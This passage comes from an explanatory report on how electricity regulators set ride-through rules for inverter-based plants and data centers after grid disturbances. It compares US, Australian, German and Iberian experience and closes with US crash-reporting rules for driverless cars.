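Several commenters then asked FERC to align the rule more closely with IEEE 2800. One, an advisory body for western states, wanted full compliance with the IEEE standard to count as compliance with NERC's. FERC declined, as it had in Order No. 901. It found no evidence that the IEEE requirements were better and said NERC was best placed to choose the technical details.

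NERC defended PRC-029-1 as more stringent than IEEE 2800, but also said it had dropped stricter limits. These statements can both be true if PRC-029-1 is stricter about exceptions. IEEE 2800 excuses plants in some situations where PRC-029-1 does not, such as when the three phases are badly unbalanced for a long time or when equipment would overheat.

Commenters also found drafting flaws. New York's reliability council argued that the standard, read literally, requires a plant to ride through a frequency disturbance indefinitely, even at zero voltage. FERC left such problems to NERC's enforcement staff and to future revisions.

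Trade associations for wind, solar and storage objected that their members faced a stricter rule than conventional power plants. PRC-024-4, NERC's *Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings for Synchronous Generators*, now covers conventional generators and the oldest types of wind turbine. It still regulates only how owners set protection, and it lets them prove an equipment limit with a dated letter or email. FERC replied that the two technologies respond differently to the same disturbance and need different rules. The objection has some merit, since conventional plants also tripped at Odessa in 2022 and NERC's original project was to require ride-through from all generators.

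### What happens to old equipment?

FERC had allowed exemptions for existing plants, but only where compliance would mean physically replacing equipment. Under PRC-029-1, the owner of a plant in service by October 1, 2026 has until October 1, 2027 to apply for an exemption. The owner must state which requirements the plant cannot meet, what it can do instead, and which piece of hardware causes the limitation. The owner must also document that new software or settings would not solve the problem.

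The exemption covers only the part of the requirement that the hardware cannot meet. If a plant can last only two of the required three seconds at 0.6 per unit, it still has to last two and comply with every other row of the table. The exemption ends when the owner replaces the hardware. Grid planners and operators get a copy of the application, so they should know which plants may drop out. But according to a footnote in the standard, the regional body checks only that the application contains all the required information before accepting it.

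The trade associations told FERC that six companies had more than 26.2 gigawatts of operating plants that would need exemptions, about a tenth of the 270-gigawatt national fleet. They warned that some of these plants might retire early, mainly because owners might be unable to prove they qualified for exemptions. A manufacturer might have closed or have no contractual duty to help, and testing old equipment could take years. The associations said an owner who could not identify the faulty part could face penalties of up to $1.6 million a day.

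Plants still under construction could not apply, because they would not be in service in time. The associations counted 22.1 gigawatts of projects that had signed connection agreements or bought equipment but could not fully comply. In their examples, a 600-megawatt wind project in Oklahoma faced $551 million in replacement and retrofit costs, or about $920 per kilowatt, while a 250-megawatt solar project in Ohio faced $19 million, or about $76 per kilowatt. These figures come from companies with a stake in the outcome.

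Developers of offshore wind farms raised a more technical objection. Many of these farms send power ashore over a direct-current link. When the voltage on land collapses, the link cannot deliver the power, so a device called a chopper burns it off as heat. One developer, Invenergy, said that a chopper trips the link after about two seconds to avoid damage. Another, Ørsted, said that the chopper then needs between 30 minutes and five hours to cool. Such a farm can survive one short dip but perhaps not all the low-voltage time that can accumulate under the ten-second rule.

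Other commenters thought the exemptions were too generous. Louisiana's utility regulator complained that grid operators would have to plan for an unknown number of plants disconnecting. It asked FERC to halve the application period to six months. Regional grid operators supported the standard as written but opposed any exemption based on cost.

FERC approved PRC-029-1 and PRC-024-4 in Order No. 909 on July 24, 2025, and kept the exemption largely as NERC had written it. It agreed with owners about proof and told NERC to clarify within a year what evidence would count. It suggested an owner's own engineering analysis, a consultant's study, the manufacturer's advice or experience from an actual event. This weakened the associations' warning that the paperwork could lead to retirements.

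FERC said it lacked the evidence to decide about the projects under construction and the offshore farms, and told NERC to consider both within the same year. It warned that the standard might fail if too many plants were exempt, and asked that any new exemptions expire once compliant technology was available. FERC also notified developers that future plants must meet the full requirements.

NERC must report on the effect of the exemptions in April 2029, 18 months after the application period ends. Until then, there will be no full public account of how much capacity is exempt.

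### Where the rules stand in 2026

The revisions FERC asked for were due only weeks before the standard took effect. Energy companies worried that some owners would be in violation on October 1, 2026 while waiting for a new exemption. In September 2025, FERC refused to clarify its order and said NERC could handle the timing itself.

Industry approved the revised standard, PRC-029-2, in a final ballot on August 7, 2026, according to the Texas RE presentation *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026). The draft excuses wind farms with direct-current links from the ten-second rule if their hardware meets a minimum capability (Mali and Davis, 2026, *Reliability Compliance Update*).

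The first compliance date, for larger plants, passed on October 1, 2026. The date for smaller plants is January 1, 2027. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), from one of the six regional bodies, shows that the requirements for larger plants depend on when they opened. Those that opened after April 1, 2025 must meet the requirements in both design and operation. Those already running by then must meet only the design requirements until they have the recorders that PRC-028-1 requires, after which their owners are also responsible for actual performance. NERC will therefore judge performance last at the plants most like those that failed from 2016 to 2023.

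Even the design deadline is flexible. In August 2026 NERC told its enforcement staff how to use discretion with owners who miss it, because there were too few qualified manufacturers and vendors to do all the work in time.

It is too early to measure the standard's effect on real disturbances, so the best evidence so far is what engineers found as they prepared for it. GE Vernova, which has more than 75 gigawatts of one type of wind turbine installed in North America, told the i2X FIRST forum that its current turbines meet the requirements. Some older ones can meet most of the requirements with new software, and the oldest can only come closer to meeting them. Elevate Energy Consulting, which assesses plants for owners, reported that owners often had to ask the manufacturer for their own settings, some of which are fixed in software where owners can't see them. It also warned that simulations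 can give false confidence because their models often leave out protective functions. GE Vernova said that one kind of simulation model it supplies does not show momentary cessation.

NERC may also miss smaller failures. In June 2026 FERC approved a revised standard on reporting events that involve inverter-based plants. But in August NERC's threshold for analyzing these events was still 500 megawatts, and Henry reported that it was under review. Three of the four solar losses on the day of the Blue Cut fire were smaller than that.

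FERC approved the second group of standards, on data and models, in February 2026, less than four months after NERC's board adopted them. Owners will have to verify their models, and planners will have to collect data uniformly. The petitions described by FERC (2026) also cover data on small systems connected to local lines. The main data standard becomes enforceable in April 2028, and two related ones in April 2029.

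The last group of standards, on planning and operational studies, was due at FERC by November 4, 2026. By late August, the planning standard had passed a final ballot, and the operational standards had passed an earlier one.

Meanwhile, NERC's standards committee discontinued 12 lower-priority projects on August 19, 2026, according to *Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali, 2026), a presentation for the grid operator PJM. One covered detailed electromagnetic transient simulations. The committee intends to reconsider the projects under a new process for writing standards, which NERC put out for comment in August.

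### From fire to enforceable rule

| Date | Step | Months since the fire |
|---|---|---|
| August 16, 2016 | Blue Cut fire | 0 |
| June 2017 | NERC's report and first alert | 10 |
| May 2018 | Second alert | 20 |
| April 2022 | IEEE 2800 | 68 |
| October 2022 | PRC-024-3 becomes enforceable | 73 |
| November 2022 | FERC proposes to order new standards | 75 |
| October 2023 | Order No. 901 | 86 |
| November 2024 | NERC files the three standards and PRC-024-4 | 98 |
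| February 2025 | FERC approves PRC-028-1 and PRC-030-1 | 102 |
| July 2025 | Order No. 909 approves PRC-029-1 and PRC-024-4 | 107 |
| February 2026 | FERC approves the data and model standards | 114 |
| October 2026 | PRC-029-1 takes effect for larger plants | 121 |
| January 2027 | PRC-029-1 takes effect for smaller plants | 124 |
| October 2027 | Last day to apply for an exemption | 133 |
| April 2029 | NERC reports on the exemptions | 151 |

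The first compliance date for PRC-029-1 is 121 months after the fire, and 86 of those months passed before FERC issued its order. NERC then took about a year to write the standards, FERC took less than nine months to approve the last of them, and owners had another 14 months to prepare. FERC could have acted sooner. The law lets it order a standard on its own initiative, and Order No. 901 says that industry had known of the problem since at least 2016.

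The delay let the engineers settle on a recovery time before it became binding. It had no such benefit for a rule on loss of synchronism, which needed no numerical target. NERC and WECC described the problem in February 2018, but no NERC standard prohibited tripping because of it until October 2026.

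## Have other countries changed their rules faster?

Six weeks after the Blue Cut fire, wind farms in South Australia cut their output because of a software setting, and the whole state lost power. Australia had a binding rule in force two years later. Germany found a dangerous setting in its solar inverters without a blackout and ordered a refit about 15 months after changing the rule for new systems. The United States took ten years. That delay was not inevitable, since Australia and Germany moved faster, but they had legal powers and incentives that NERC lacked.

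### South Australia and the turbines that counted dips

On September 28, 2016, tornadoes damaged three 275-kilovolt lines in South Australia, and the faults caused six voltage dips within two minutes. Nine wind farms cut their output by 456 megawatts in under seven seconds. The line from the neighboring state of Victoria made up the shortfall until it overloaded and disconnected. That left South Australia about 1,000 megawatts short of its 1,826-megawatt demand. The frequency fell too fast for automatic load shedding to work, and about 850,000 customers lost power. This account comes from *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the final report of the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid.

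The turbines rode through each dip as designed, but at eight of the nine farms they stopped or cut their output once the number of dips passed a limit. At five farms the limit was two dips in two minutes, and at the other three it was five. The ninth farm stopped supplying current during dips and recovered slowly, much as the Californian solar plants had.

The limit existed because each dip strains a turbine's mechanical parts and heats the resistors that burn off power the grid cannot take, so a turbine may need time to cool. Some data centers have similar counters. AEMO had not known about the limit because the owners' simulation models left it out, and AEMO judged ride-through mainly from recordings of real faults, which had not revealed the problem. AEMO's simulations indicate that the state would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had kept running.

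On October 3, five days after the blackout, AEMO began treating the loss of several wind farms at once as a credible event and restricted their output until the owners raised the limits. The owners found they could raise the limits somewhat without harming the turbines.

| Installed capacity (MW) | Dips allowed in two minutes, September 2016 | Dips allowed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 351 | 2 | 6 |
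| 155 | 2 | 15 to 19 |
| 372 | 5 | 20 |

On March 3, 2017, three severe faults hit the South Australian grid within two seconds. All the operating wind farms that had previously been set to ride through only two voltage dips stayed connected with their new settings. AEMO thought some or all of their turbines would likely have disconnected under the old ones.

Australia therefore repaired most of the affected turbines in about five months without a new technical rule. Unlike NERC's alerts, AEMO's restriction cost owners money every windy day until they changed the setting.

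#### The new rule

AEMO found that no minimum requirement in the national performance standards would have prevented the loss. It asked for new standards in August 2017. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the country's electricity rules, adopted them on September 27, 2018, and the rule took effect on October 5. According to AEMC's *Generator technical performance standards* (2018), the commission's consultants surveyed manufacturers to learn which requirements off-the-shelf equipment could already meet.

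It sets two levels for each requirement. A plant that meets the upper level cannot be refused a connection on that ground, and one that falls below the lower level must be refused. Anything in between is negotiable, but the developer has to propose a level as close to the upper one as practicable.

For repeated dips, the upper level is 15 disturbances in five minutes, and the lower level is six. Both have exceptions. At the upper level, a plant no longer has to stay connected once its voltage has spent more than 1.8 seconds below 90 percent of normal within the five minutes. Protective equipment cleared the 2016 faults in 0.08 to 0.12 seconds, so 15 faults of the longer kind would just reach that total:

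15 × 0.12 = 1.8 seconds.

The lower level is much weaker and requires a plant to survive only up to three disturbances in any 30 seconds. In 2016 the last four dips came within about 16 seconds, so a new plant that met only the lower level would not have to ride through a repeat of the event that prompted the rule. AEMC accepted this because faults in quick succession can damage some conventional generators and wind turbines, as it explained in *Rules made now change begins*.

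The rule covers new connections, and existing plants kept their agreed standards. It also requires AEMO to review the standards at least every five years. The first review led to a further update, AEMC's *Improving the NEM access standards* (2025). Separately, AEMC reduced the reactive current that new inverter-based plants must be able to supply during a fault, according to RenewEconomy's *Big win for wind and solar*. The original requirement had been one of the hurdles that followed the blackout.

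#### The penalties

The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) took four wind farm operators to court in 2019. According to the AER, the Federal Court ordered them to pay A$6.15 million in total, including A$3.5 million from three subsidiaries of the energy company AGL. The last judgment came in June 2022, almost six years after the blackout.

The court did not penalize the operators for causing the blackout. The New Daily's *Wind farms face stiff penalties for SA blackout* (2021) reported that AGL's lawyer told the court the regulator had not alleged this, and called three such dips "almost an unheard-of possibility". AGL's offense was running its turbines for more than three years on ride-through settings that neither AEMO nor the grid owner had approved in writing. The judge found that withholding accurate settings from AEMO compromised AEMO's ability to work out the grid's safe limits. All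 four operators also had to update their written performance standards and have an independent expert review them.

This gave owners a reason to know and disclose their settings, which many American owners could not do as late as 2023. But the penalties came long after the repair, so they cannot explain why it was fast.

### Germany and the 50.2 Hz cliff

European grids run at 50 Hz. When supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises, and until April 2011 German rules told every generator on a local line to disconnect if the frequency passed 50.2 Hz. Engineers wrote the rule when such generators were few. By 2011 Germany had so much rooftop solar that a moderate surplus on a sunny day could disconnect thousands of megawatts at once and cause a severe shortage.

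Analysts could see this without a blackout because the threshold was in the rules and they could add up the solar systems that had to follow it. The four German transmission operators, the solar industry association and the standards body VDE/FNN commissioned a study from the consultancy Ecofys and the University of Stuttgart. It recommended refitting about 315,000 systems with a combined capacity of 9,000 megawatts, according to VDE/FNN's *Nachrüstung von Solarstromanlagen zur Lösung der 50,2-Hz-Problematik geplant* (2011). European engineers plan for a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, a third of that total.

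The remedy was to make inverters reduce their output gradually. In a typical setting, output falls by 40 percent for each hertz above 50.2. If all 9,000 megawatts were running at full power and the frequency reached 50.3 Hz, the refitted systems would cut

9,000 × 0.40 × 0.1 = 360 megawatts.

Under the old rule they would have cut all 9,000.

The government's ordinance, the *Verordnung zum Erlass der Systemstabilitätsverordnung und zur Änderung der Anreizregulierungsverordnung* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2012), took effect on July 26, 2012. It gave the job to the local network operators instead of the owners. The operators had to send a qualified technician, and owners had to let the technician in. The first deadline, August 2013, was for systems above 100 kilowatts, and the last, December 2014, was for those between 10 and 30 kilowatts.

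The ordinance also required changes to old inverters, depending on what each could do. If an inverter could reduce its output gradually, a technician turned that function on. If it could not, the technician gave it a new cut-off frequency. These frequencies were spread evenly across the fleet, up to 51 Hz on local lines, so that a rising frequency would switch off the old inverters in small groups. Inverters that allowed neither change were exempt, so nobody had to buy a new one.

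Network operators could recover half the cost through customers' network charges. The other half went into the renewable energy surcharge on electricity bills. Owners paid only if they insisted on their own electrician, and that electrician charged more. VDE/FNN had estimated the total cost for solar systems at €65 million to €175 million, or about €7 to €19 per kilowatt.

The final program was larger than the study had proposed because it included some older systems and plants on medium-voltage lines. Döring, Beier and colleagues (2018), in *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen*, estimated that it covered about 500,000 systems and 14,500 megawatts, and reported that the 50.2 Hz refit was complete. They estimated that between 2,650 and 3,350 megawatts on local lines could still drop out together, against a target of 3,160. They warned that nobody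 knew exactly how the inverters with staggered cut-offs would behave, because the ordinance had not specified how quickly they had to react. A second program, begun in 2015, covered wind, biomass, hydroelectric and combined heat and power plants.

### What failed in Spain and Portugal

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely in the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Operators from two unaffected countries led the 49-member panel.

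Voltage on a high-voltage line depends heavily on reactive power. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rises if they stop. Between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17, three groups of plants in Spain disconnected, taking 355, 727 and 928 megawatts offline. Each disconnection reduced the amount of reactive power being absorbed, which raised the voltage and tripped more plants. Automatic load shedding could not help, because it corrects a shortage of power and the problem was excess voltage.

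Inverter-based and conventional plants both contributed. Many Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, meaning they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Suppose a solar plant produces 200 megawatts and absorbs 40 megavars (the unit of reactive power). If its output falls to 100 megawatts, it absorbs only 20 megavars, even if the voltage is already too high. A plant that controlled voltage would absorb more as the voltage rose.

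Conventional plants were supposed to control voltage, but the panel found their support ineffective. The rules required them to meet a reactive power target 75 percent of the time, but did not specify how quickly they should respond and imposed no financial consequence for missing the target. Some plants did not meet the requirement. Spain's grid operator also had equipment that absorbs reactive power, but staff switched it by hand, and only about 58 percent of the equipment's capacity was connected a minute before the collapse.

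Protection settings made things worse. The panel found that many settings differed from the applicable requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room for the voltage to rise before plants disconnected.

The panel found no single cause of the collapse, and its report does not support the claim that Spain simply had too much solar power. A year later, researchers at UKERC, a British energy research center, wrote that neither an excess of renewable energy nor a lack of inertia had caused the collapse. But the report does not rule out that solar plants contributed. They were in all three groups that disconnected first, and small rooftop systems disconnected too.

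Some rules changed quickly. In June 2025 Spain's energy regulator approved a revised procedure that lets renewable plants control voltage, though work on it had begun before the blackout. In March 2026 the panel was still recommending changes to voltage limits, control modes and protection settings, and said regulatory frameworks needed to adapt.

### Why some rules came sooner

| Case | Starting point | Binding rule | Time to the rule | Existing plants |
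|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia | Blackout, September 2016 | October 2018 | 24 months | Most affected farms changed settings within months, under an output restriction |
| Germany | New rule for new systems, April 2011 | July 2012 | 15 months | Refit required by the end of 2014 |
| Spain | Blackout, April 2025 | June 2025, for one procedure | 2 months, with earlier drafting | Wider changes still under recommendation in March 2026 |

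Australia and the United States differed more in how long they waited to start writing a rule than in how long the writing took. AEMO requested the Australian rule ten months after the blackout, and AEMC made it 13 months later. FERC issued its order 86 months after the fire and approved the resulting ride-through standard 21 months later.

The severity of the harm explains some of this. A statewide blackout is hard to ignore, while no customer lost power because of the Blue Cut fire. Severe harm isn't necessary, though, since Germany moved faster than Australia without a blackout. Anyone could calculate Germany's hazard from one published number. American investigators kept finding new causes, many of them in software that neither planners nor owners understood. That is a fair excuse for a slow start on some requirements, but not on momentary cessation, which NERC had explained by 2017.

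Legal powers mattered too. AEMO could restrict a plant's output within days, and the German government could order a refit under a section of the energy act that parliament had rewritten in July 2011. FERC could have ordered a standard much earlier than it did.

Cost may matter most for old equipment. The German refit was cheap, customers shared the bill, and no owner had to replace an inverter. American owners faced their own costs, which trade associations estimated at far more per kilowatt than the German refit. This helps explain their resistance.

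The experience of other European countries suggests that knowledge and low cost are still not enough. These countries share a grid with Germany and faced the same 50.2 Hz problem, but by the end of 2018 only Germany and Italy had carried out refits, according to Döring and colleagues. France, Belgium and the Czech Republic preferred to wait for the old inverters to wear out. The grid operators responded by making countries that had not fixed the problem buy extra reserves in proportion to the risk they posed. Swissgrid, the Swiss operator, described this as an added incentive to refit.

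## Is the same failure now appearing in data centers?

Yes, but data centers leave the grid with too much generation, whereas after the Blue Cut fire it suddenly had too little. On July 22, 2026, a power line in Northern Virginia faulted, and data centers drawing about 3,800 megawatts switched to their own backup supplies in under two minutes. Protective equipment had cleared the fault normally, and no utility had disconnected anyone.

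When demand suddenly drops, power plants supply more power than the grid is using, so their generators speed up and the frequency rises. The voltage rises too. Heavy current lowers the voltage along a line, and utilities connect capacitors to raise it again. If the current suddenly falls while the capacitors are still connected, they push the voltage too high.

### How a data center decides to leave

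Even a short voltage dip can crash a computer, so data centers put an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between the grid and their equipment. It measures the incoming voltage continuously and takes over when the voltage falls too low. NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, describes three common responses:

| Design | What happens in a dip | When the demand returns to the grid |
|---|---|---|
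| Batteries, in large units of 2 to 5 megawatts or small ones in each rack | Electronics switch the computers to battery power | Automatically, soon after the voltage recovers |
| Flywheel and diesel engine | The flywheel supplies power while the engine starts | Usually when staff switch it back by hand |
| Counter, added to a battery design | The site moves to backup after a set number of dips, typically three in one minute | When staff reconnect it by hand |

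The dip counter does the most harm to the grid. Bauer (2025), in a NERC presentation, called it the "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. It presumably exists because several dips in a row look like the start of an outage. Wind turbines in South Australia had a similar limit before the 2016 blackout, though theirs protected the machinery.

### July 2024: three dips in 16 seconds

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. Circuit breakers at both ends automatically tried to reconnect the line, and every attempt fed the fault again. Each resulting dip pulled the local voltage down to between 0.25 and 0.40 per unit. The last column of the table shows the number of dips in the minute up to that point, calculated from the times NERC published.

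| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length (milliseconds) | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | 2 |

At the third voltage dip, about 1,260 megawatts of demand disconnected from the grid for hours. By then, the voltage had been low for a total of a sixth of a second. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all from data centers, and utility equipment did not disconnect any of it. Counters set to trigger at five dips a minute would not have been triggered.

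The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and the voltage to 1.07 per unit. Neither rise endangered the grid, although operators had to disconnect capacitors. NERC advised grid companies to require computer models of large customers, study how much demand one fault could remove, and consider the data centers when they set automatic reclosing. It did not settle whether its standards should cover data centers.

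About 1,500 more megawatts of load disconnected from the grid in the same area on February 17, 2025, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. NERC's January 2026 *Incident Review* described similar behavior at cryptocurrency mines.

### July 2026: the same schedule, a larger loss

*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's account alongside preliminary findings from Dominion Energy, the local utility. At 7:56 a.m., a conductor pulled out of its sleeve on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the sleeve overheat. This caused a short circuit between two phases, which the protection cleared within two to three cycles each time.

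The breakers reclosed immediately, and again about 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the fault. In 2024, the later attempts came after 16, 21, 76 and 82 seconds. Eighteen months after NERC's advice on reclosing, a line in the same area was still following almost the same schedule.

Dominion logged a 2,970-megawatt loss of demand 24 seconds after the fault. Another 1,099 megawatts disconnected about a minute later, which PJM attributes to high voltage caused by the first loss. The two losses add up to slightly more than the net loss, perhaps because some demand had already returned. High voltage similarly drove the Spanish collapse, but there it disconnected power plants. In Virginia, automatic equipment disconnected capacitors, and operators connected reactors to absorb reactive power.

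The frequency rose to 60.092 Hz, a smaller change than at Blue Cut even though the loss was three times as large, because the Eastern grid is much bigger than the Western one. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centers returned within 30. Residents reported flickering lights and noises from their refrigerators, according to *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026).

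It was the largest event of its kind in PJM's history. The data centers in the two affected areas together draw at most about 6,400 megawatts, so one fault took roughly three-fifths or more of their demand off the grid. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues that the campuses trip together because companies copied reference designs from one to the next. This is a common-mode failure like the one in the solar plants.

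It is less certain that counters caused the 2026 loss. The first wave of losses came after four dips, which is consistent with a counter, but a counter with a limit of three should have acted eight seconds earlier. Slow readings could explain the delay. PJM said only that the cause was probably how the sites respond to low voltage.

### Why the advice did not reach the settings

*Expert Panel on Large Load Tools and Efforts* (McCurry, 2026) reports that NERC formed a task force on large loads in October 2024 and sent a Level 2 alert in September 2025. The alert went to grid companies because data centers were not registered with NERC. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NERC Continues Focus on Large Load Interconnections* (2025), lists the alert's recommendations, including better studies before a site connects, more thorough testing before it opens, and agreed procedures for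 operating it.

NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) found that many companies had no specific procedures for large loads and no process for agreeing with others on protection settings. Many replied that they were waiting for another organization.

NERC therefore issued a Level 3 alert on May 4, 2026. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) concludes that companies "generally did not have sufficient processes" for these risks, and lists seven essential actions. For example, planners should collect UPS settings and grid owners should install fault recorders, but NERC again sent the alert to grid companies.

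One action asked planners and grid owners to keep normally cleared faults from cutting off computing loads. Its definition excluded customer-initiated reductions, which made up the entire loss in 2024. For those reductions, grid owners were to work with customers to improve ride-through "where possible". Replies were due on August 3, twelve days after the second big event.

### From alerts to mandatory standards

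On July 16, six days before that event, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file the first standards by December 31 and a plan for more by March 1, 2027. NERC already intended to file by the end of the year, but FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines".

NERC (2026) drafted three new standards and revised two existing ones on connecting new facilities. CLO-001 covers studies and models, CLO-002 covers operating data and communications, and CLO-003 covers protection and disturbance recording. According to ERCOT (2026), planners must require data under the CLO-001 draft on when a site trips, how it rides through a disturbance and how it recovers.

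None of these standards sets a minimum for ride-through. Wharton expects a standard with that minimum in 2027. NERC's working group published a draft of the technical minimum on July 30, eight days after the event. Collecting settings first makes sense, since wrong models had hidden the solar problem for years. But a planner who knows that a site will disconnect after three voltage dips still cannot require it to stay connected.

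*Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the standards passed their final ballot in October. They apply to computing loads of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above. In May, NERC was considering lower thresholds of 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts. For inverters, by contrast, NERC had lowered its threshold because the original one excluded so many plants. A cluster of 40-megawatt data centers with identical settings could still disconnect from the grid at the same time, and none of them would have to register.

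#### The stricter rules in PJM and Texas

*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November. PJM's goes further on ride-through. The version presented in September (PJM, 2026) would require existing and future large loads to stay connected during normally cleared faults, with minimum requirements for voltage and frequency. PJM was also responding to a June 18 FERC order that criticized its tariff for having no ride-through requirement.

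Texas already has such a rule. ERCOT proposed it in November 2025, the state regulator approved it on July 9, 2026, and it took effect on August 1.

ERCOT has also given data centers a reason to disclose what their equipment can do. If a site's trip settings are in doubt, planners are to assume that it trips whenever the voltage stays below 0.75 per unit for 20 milliseconds, and that it stays offline for the rest of the simulation. All six voltage dips in Virginia in 2024 would have met that condition. If a site documents better performance, planners use a more favorable model. The early solar models had the opposite effect, because a wrong model could make a plant look safer than it was.

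### Faster than for inverters, with one exception

| Step | Inverters: months after August 2016 | Data centers: months after July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| NERC publishes its investigation | 10 | 6 |
| First NERC alert | 10 | 14 |
| Texas regulator approves a ride-through rule | 97 | 24 |
| FERC orders mandatory standards | 86 | 24 |
| NERC files the first of those standards | 99 | 28 |
| NERC files a ride-through standard | 99 | Expected in 2027 (30 to 41) |

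FERC issued its order more than five years sooner than it had for inverters. One likely reason is the speed of construction. FERC cited unprecedented growth in demand, and the Energy Secretary had already told it in October 2025 to consider new rules for connecting large loads. Under its action plan for large loads, NERC also worked on the alert, the registration of data centers and the standards at the same time, instead of trying advice first as it had with inverters.

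PJM compared the data centers with inverters, for which it had adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines in 2019. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, urged early requirements for large loads because the industry had imposed requirements on wind and solar late, at great cost.

But the rules NERC produced in those 28 months are narrower. Its first filing for inverters included a ride-through standard, while its first filing for data centers mainly requires companies to supply information and coordinate.

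The first alert is the exception in the table, taking four months longer. The delay mattered because NERC had identified a specific, adjustable setting by January 2025. After Blue Cut, a manufacturer changed one setting across its fleet within months. NERC did not arrange a similar change to the counters, although the review had named the typical values and the owners had explained them. It sent general advice to companies that did not control the settings, an approach that had worked badly with solar plants. Grid companies could have changed the reclosing schedule themselves, but the line that failed in 2026 still had the old one.

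### What the data center industry objects to

A UPS that switches to battery during a dip is working as intended, and the computers keep running. Savalia summarizes the owners' reasoning as "a transfer to battery costs nothing and a dropped rack costs everything." Data center owners therefore have even less reason to change than solar plant owners, who at least lose sales when a plant trips.

Riding through a disturbance also creates difficulties, according to POWER Magazine's article. It lets the disturbance reach further into the building than current designs allow. Owners would have to share protection settings, install recorders, and test their sites at 10 percent above and below normal voltage with the computers running. Some UPS software was never meant to be adjusted this way, some design changes take years, and some existing equipment cannot comply at all.

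PJM says the data centers are disconnecting from the grid much too early. According to PJM, Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its Operating Committee, said that the fault in the July event had cleared normally and the data centers should have stayed connected. PJM has offered to work out a transition plan with existing sites for old equipment, which falls short of promising exemptions like those many solar and wind owners needed.

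The industry has a stronger case on coordination. Nobody can set a counter well without knowing how often the local line will reclose, and Savalia asks utilities to publish those schedules. The nearly identical intervals of 2024 and 2026 support this request, but they also show that both sides could have reduced the loss. Utilities could have changed the reclosing, and data centers could have raised the counter's limit or removed it. Savalia, whose views are personal, wants the industry to retire such counters and document its real capabilities before someone else chooses the settings.

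It is harder to judge whether firm rules slow construction. In *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026), the head of the power infrastructure developer ON.energy argues that they do not, citing the first facilities built to the Texas standard. Those facilities were only about to come online in November, and ON.energy has a commercial interest in the answer.

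## What happens to the rules after a driverless car fails?

A driverless car, like an inverter, runs software that acts before anyone can step in. In the United States, the companies behind these cars must also report crashes by law, a duty that inverter makers and data centers did not have when their equipment began to fail. After serious failures, regulators have forced the company involved to repair its cars or take them off the road within weeks, but they have seldom changed the rules for other companies.

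### Which crashes a company has to report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The order uses a power in the vehicle safety law to demand reports, but it does not set a standard for how cars must drive. It binds only the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025.

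The crash-reporting requirement covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, so a company still has to report if the system handed back control just before the impact.

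| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to the hospital, an airbag deployment, or a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report for this alone |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
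| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

The time limit for reporting starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

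Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to update those reports after ten days. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that one-day reports required staff to be on call on weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a notable crash. The amendment dropped the ten-day updates, the monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, and most duplicate reports. NHTSA estimates that yearly paperwork fell from 31,319 hours to 19,208. The agency asked for comments in March 2026 and received 14, many proposing changes, but left the order unchanged.

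### What the crash reports leave out

NHTSA expects about 5,400 crashes of automated driving systems a year, but its crash-reporting order does not require companies to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. The crash counts alone therefore can't show which company has the higher crash rate. Suppose one company has 60 crashes in 30 million miles and another has 10 in 1 million. The first has six times as many crashes, but its rate is 2 per million miles, compared with 10 for the second.

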